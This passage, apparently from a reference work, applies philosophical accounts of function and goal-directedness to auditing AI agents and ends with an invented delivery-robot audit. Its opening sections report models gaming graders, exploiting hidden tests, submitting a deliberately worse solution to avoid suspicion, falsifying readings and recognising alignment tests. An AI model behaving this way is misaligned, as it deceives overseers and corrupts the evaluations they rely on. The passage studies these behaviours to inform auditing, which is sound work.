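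A better test is to change the suspected reason inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did this during the training of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found a representation of the grader in the model's activations, and steering the model away from that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This shows that information about the grader helped the model score well, whether or not the model wrote about the grader.

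Some models also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and describe it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do, although the prompts didn't mention training. In these examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared.

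If reasoning about later versions of itself does guide the model, none of the simple hypotheses fits well. A model that cared only about its present grade would have no reason to consider later versions, and a model acting from habit wouldn't need to reason about them. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well until training ended. But a handful of transcripts can't show how often the reasoning changes what the model does, and a model that has read about AI safety might write such passages without acting on them.

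Reports that models have gamed their grading are also hard to interpret. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Any of the three hypotheses could explain this, since training may have rewarded a particular trick before anyone noticed it. A habit is a less natural explanation for a case Anthropic reported, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

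### Models that recognise a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. They also report earlier evidence that recognising alignment tests affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

A model's disposition can be masked when it recognises a test, which is a particular problem for tests of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues show a model that sided with the user against the grader because, by its own account, it thought graders would reward this. Its action alone would suggest that it was serving the user. GPT-5.5 also treated an explicit conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its program in the user's preferred style.

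Changing a model's beliefs in advance keeps this conflict out of the prompt, but it doesn't make the task look natural. A late o3 checkpoint that had learned about the parties' preferences still considered whether its honesty was being tested, concluded that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These rates count only what the models wrote, and they come from different models, so they can't be compared.

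Later training may remove the signs of reward-seeking without removing the motive. In one test, a model had to record readings above a permitted limit and could avoid penalties by falsifying them. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the rates of metagaming and misaligned actions in this test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, respectively. The model may have learned to value honesty for its own sake, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty and stopped writing about them. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations. If the released model began to falsify its records after learning that the grader no longer rewarded honesty, it had probably been behaving well for the sake of the grade.

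## The accounts compared, and an order for the tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually want an account of function to explain something, to distinguish functions from lucky benefits, and to leave room for malfunction. Someone auditing a neural network, by contrast, mainly wants to know what it will do in a new situation, and may have no record of its training. The table compares the accounts of functions and goals on six practical points. Its last column covers the inner representation of a goal that Okasha suggests goal-directed systems may share.

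| | Etiological | Cybernetic | Dispositional | Inner goal representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Training records, or retraining | Recovery after disturbances | Behaviour across a stated range of circumstances | A decoded goal, and edits to it that redirect the agent |
| Available for a frozen model without training records? | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, but only for a sample of the circumstances | Yes, with access to activations |
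| Picks out one goal? | Often not, if several effects helped to earn reward | Only among outcomes that a test has separated | Only among outcomes that would come apart in the stated range | Picks out an inner state, but not always what it stands for |
| Wrongly admits | A gas leak, on Wright's formula | A ball in a bowl | Any goal that a user could ask for, if the range includes such requests | A thermostat, if its dial counts as a representation |
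| Wrongly excludes | The chance duplicate of a trained agent | A cat at an empty mousehole | A goal that something masks, on simple versions | An animal that tracks its progress instead of its goal |
| Predicts behaviour in new situations? | Weakly | Yes, if they resemble the tests | Yes, within the stated range | Yes, once something has set the inner state |

### The entries that matter most

Biologists also have to manage without historical records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ron Amundson and George Lauder's argument that palaeontologists cannot use the etiological account because they generally can't find out what selection favoured in extinct animals. Palaeontologists have to work out what a fossil's parts could have contributed to the living animal. Someone with an undocumented network is in a similar position, but can run the network thousands of times.

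The missing history may still matter, because different histories can produce the same behaviour in one test and different behaviour in the next. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which people came to fear a picture of a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. Knowing their different histories gave a reason to try a second test, in which the face appeared too briefly for conscious sight. In that test, the people who had only heard about the shock stopped reacting.

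No account reliably picks out a single goal. Okasha thinks that choosing "the" function from a chain of effects is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* credits Amin and Singh with showing that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer designs the environments and the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Real networks won't meet all these conditions, but an auditor can still design environments that separate outcomes that occurred together in earlier ones.

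The last row of the table matters most for safety. A dispositional verdict, if correct, predicts what the agent would do throughout a stated range. It is hard to establish because an auditor can test only a sample, and Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour may not constrain an agent's choice in a changed environment at all. A cybernetic verdict covers less but may need only a few hundred disturbances. An etiological verdict need not predict anything, because a thing can have a function that it never performs. An auditor therefore needs to answer the dispositional question, using the other three columns as evidence.

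Whether an account excludes a system can depend on the version of the account. Butlin's version of the etiological account requires learning that takes later consequences into account. If DQN's discount factor were 0, its error would be R − Q(s, a) and it would learn only about immediate reward, so by his test it would presumably have no goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* regards near-sighted agents as less dangerous than far-sighted ones but no less goal-directed, since the two may differ only in a discount parameter. This second view seems better for an audit, because a near-sighted agent can still do harm.

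### Shea's task functions

Since the etiological and cybernetic accounts fail in different cases, it is natural to try combining them. Shea does this with his concept of a *task function*. Slightly simplified, an outcome is a task function of a system if

- the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions, and
- either natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's own survival has stabilised this behaviour, or someone deliberately designed the system to produce the outcome.

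Shea illustrates the idea with a machine that moves along a line. It stores a target position t, registers its own position r, and moves according to the difference, t − r. If the target is 8 and the machine is at 3, the difference is 5 and it moves right. If someone pushes it to 11, the difference is −3 and it moves back. Now suppose the target changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a charging point, and charging fixes the target there. Before this, the machine reliably reached each target, but doing so was not a task function. Afterwards, reaching the charger is a task function, and the machine has failed if a fault makes it stop elsewhere.

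Requiring both robustness and history narrows the class of systems that qualify. It excludes the ball in the bowl, which has no suitable history. Shea also considers a ball that shakes itself and so reaches the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points. He excludes it because it does not respond to any input. The leak in the gas hose is also excluded because none of the listed processes stabilised it.

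But if we treat the combination as a test for goals, AlexNet still passes. It labels many different pictures of pandas correctly, and training stabilised this. Shea deliberately doesn't require a system to have several ways of reaching an outcome. He would count a plant that scatters seeds in all directions, as long as it responds to several cues about the season and some seeds land in patches of light. This is reasonable for Shea's purpose of explaining what internal states represent, but neither AlexNet nor the plant corrects its course as Nagel required.

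A combined test also tends to exclude whatever either of its parts excludes. For example, the chance duplicate of a trained network has no task functions. Shea avoids some of the other exclusions. His robustness condition does not require a target to be present on every occasion, so it does not exclude the cat at the empty mousehole. According to Butlin, the supervised copy of an agent has no goal. Under Shea's design condition, the copy can have the same task functions as the original if engineers made it to do what the original did.

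A test that requires both robustness and the right history excludes goal misgeneralization, which is its most serious omission for AI safety. Touching the end wall earned the CoinRun agents no reward, and nobody designed them to do it. Reaching the wall is therefore not one of their task functions, so the test misses this unintended goal.

Shea accepts a similar result in an example from the philosopher Paul Pietroski. Imaginary creatures called kimus climb hills at dusk because the red of the sun attracts them, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski thought the kimus must represent redness, since nothing in them responds to snorfs. On Shea's theory, they represent the direction that is free of snorfs, because this explains why the behaviour lasted. If snorfs moved onto the hills, Shea's description would explain why climbing had become a mistake. But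 the location of the red light is more useful for predicting where a kimu will go.

### An order for the tests

The accounts are more useful for suggesting tests than for combining into one definition. The following order is this reference's proposal, not an established procedure.

1. Use the training history to list candidate goals.
2. Disturb the agent, and discard outcomes that it does not defend.
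3. Change what the remaining outcomes are worth and which actions lead to them, to separate goals from habits.
4. Look inside the network to find out whether it searches.

The training history comes first because it shows which outcomes coincided during training and therefore need to be separated. It can't show which of them the agent now pursues. If there are no records, the auditor can start with what the developers wanted and add any other outcome that regularly occurs when the agent succeeds.

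Perturbation comes next because it takes fairly little effort and can shorten the list. The auditor should also check that the agent is competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured agents' performance on levels where the intended goal and an unintended one coincided, and almost all the training methods produced agents that did well there. On levels where the two goals differed, it also scored the agents by the unintended goal, which they had never been trained on. This helps distinguish an agent that is pursuing another goal from one that is incompetent.

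The auditor can't use revaluation until they know which outcome to make worthless. The results also need a baseline, and Schulz and Scheuber recommend an identical copy of the machine that has not had the experience in question, run many times under the same conditions. This is a better comparison than psychologists can get with animals, which can't be copied. Clearing the network's memory afterwards shows whether a change in behaviour was stored there or in the weights.

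Inspection is the slowest step, and it is easier once the auditor knows what to look for. It also shows whether the network is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, which is a separate question from whether it is an agent. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of a further kind of agency. A network could therefore pass the first three steps without being an optimizer in that sense.

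If a language model may recognise tests, the auditor should examine its internals earlier, because its behaviour in the second and third steps could be a response to being tested. With any network, a later result may add a candidate to the list, in which case the auditor returns to an earlier step.

### An invented audit of a delivery robot

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that drives a delivery robot around simulated warehouses. Each warehouse has four docks, coloured blue, red, green and yellow. One dock has a scanner with a flashing light, and the policy earns 10 points when the robot puts a parcel down beside it. Certain patches of floor drain the robot's battery, which loses the policy points, and the policy learns to remember where they are within an episode. Each run starts in a loading bay with two doors. The company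 freezes the weights and asks an auditor what the robot is trying to do.

In all 50,000 warehouses in the training records, the scanner was at the blue dock, which was against the north wall in 90 per cent of them. The policy could therefore be directed at the scanner, the blue dock or the north wall. The robot earned points only for putting parcels by the scanner, so on the etiological account the policy's function is to take parcels to the scanner. Butlin would add that the robot has a goal, since its training credited earlier moves for the later reward.

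In 200 new warehouses laid out like the training ones, the robot delivers 196 parcels, so it is competent. The auditor then builds 300 warehouses with the scanner at the red dock and no dock on the north wall. Each run starts with the robot on the open floor, and the auditor later relocates it to a random place. The robot reaches the blue dock first in 264 runs, the scanner in 18 and the north wall in 9, and runs out of time in the other 9. After being relocated, it makes 1,000 moves at points where the blue dock and the scanner lie in opposite directions, 900 of them towards the blue dock. With a chance rate of 0.5, persistence is 0.8 for the blue dock and −0.8 for the scanner. When the auditor replays the moves from undisturbed runs, the robot reaches the blue dock in only 11 of 300 attempts, so the live robot must be using what it sees.

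The etiological and cybernetic accounts disagree about a robot that carries its parcel to an empty blue dock. It is reaching its goal according to the cybernetic account, but according to the etiological account it is failing at what training shaped it to do. Shea's combination agrees with the etiological account, because training stabilised delivery to the scanner, and the robot achieved it robustly in warehouses like those it trained in. The auditor could not settle this by collecting more runs, since both accounts fit every path the robot has taken. But the cybernetic verdict is more useful for predicting the next run, because the robot goes to the blue dock in 87 of 100 warehouses when the scanner is at the green dock.

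The third step tests whether going to the blue dock is a habit. In training, the left door of the loading bay always led to the blue dock and the right door to the others. The auditor puts one copy of the robot in a separate room, where the floor at a blue dock drains its battery. An identical copy has its battery drained at a grey pillar instead. Back in the loading bay, the first copy chooses the left door in 34 of 100 runs and the second in 94. The robot's choice of door therefore depends on what the blue dock is worth, even before it can see the dock.

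The auditor then swaps the areas behind the doors and lets the robot go through each door once. It still chooses the left door in 91 of the next 100 runs, compared with 95 for a copy that has not experienced the swap. The robot has passed the revaluation test and failed the contingency test.

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on animals and machines, discusses a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In a *successor representation*, an agent stores how often it can expect to visit each later state s′ after its present one, counting distant visits for less. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) is what the later state is worth, the value of the present state is

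V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′).

Suppose M is 0.9 for reaching the blue dock after the left door and 0.9 for reaching the red dock after the right. If the blue dock is worth 10 and the red dock 2, the left door is worth 9 and the right 1.8. If the blue dock's worth drops to −5, the left door's worth drops to −4.5 and the agent immediately changes doors. If the areas are swapped instead, the stored values of M are wrong, and the agent still rates the left door at 9 until it relearns them. According to the review, early revaluation experiments with animals changed only the rewards, so they could not distinguish planning from this mechanism.

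Longer training may also have made the robot less flexible. In simulations in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent trained for longer was slower to stop responding when its action no longer brought the reward. The auditor repeats the swap with a checkpoint from early in the robot's training, which changes doors in 58 of 100 runs. The final robot's choice of door is thus partly a habit, even though it depends on what the blue dock is worth.

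In the fourth step, the auditor trains a probe to read the robot's destination from the network's activations. The probe identifies the correct square of floor in 91 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for a network with random weights. When the auditor edits the activations to mark a square beside the green dock, the robot goes there by an open route in 74 of 100 runs, compared with 6 for random edits of the same size. The network therefore has an inner state that works like a goal.

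So far there is no good evidence that the network searches, as it would have to do to be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The auditor can decode only one route at a time, and silencing the units most active at junctions barely affects how often the robot takes the shorter of two routes (89 runs in 100 instead of 91). The network may represent alternatives in a form the auditor missed.

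The probe also reveals a mistake in the list of candidates. In one warehouse a blue tarpaulin covers some shelves, and the decoded destination moves to the tarpaulin as soon as the robot sees it. The auditor returns to the second step and builds 100 warehouses in which a blue tarpaulin is nearer than the blue dock. The robot takes its parcel to the tarpaulin in 83 of them, so "any large blue surface" describes its goal better than "the blue dock".

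Philosophers could still disagree, as they do about the frog, over whether the inner state represents something blue or the place where parcels should go, because both descriptions fit the same behaviour.

A dispositional verdict has to specify the conditions it covers. In warehouses with a large blue surface that does not drain the battery, the robot goes to such a surface more than 80 per cent of the time. This result does not cover warehouses without one, so the auditor tests 100 of those too. In 22 runs the robot delivers the parcel to the scanner, and in the other 78 it drives around until time runs out. The auditor could not have predicted that figure from the earlier results.

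The company could restore most deliveries by making sure that only the dock with the scanner is painted blue. On the etiological account, the robot would then be doing what it is for. On the cybernetic account, its goal would be unchanged, and it would still carry parcels to a blue tarpaulin.
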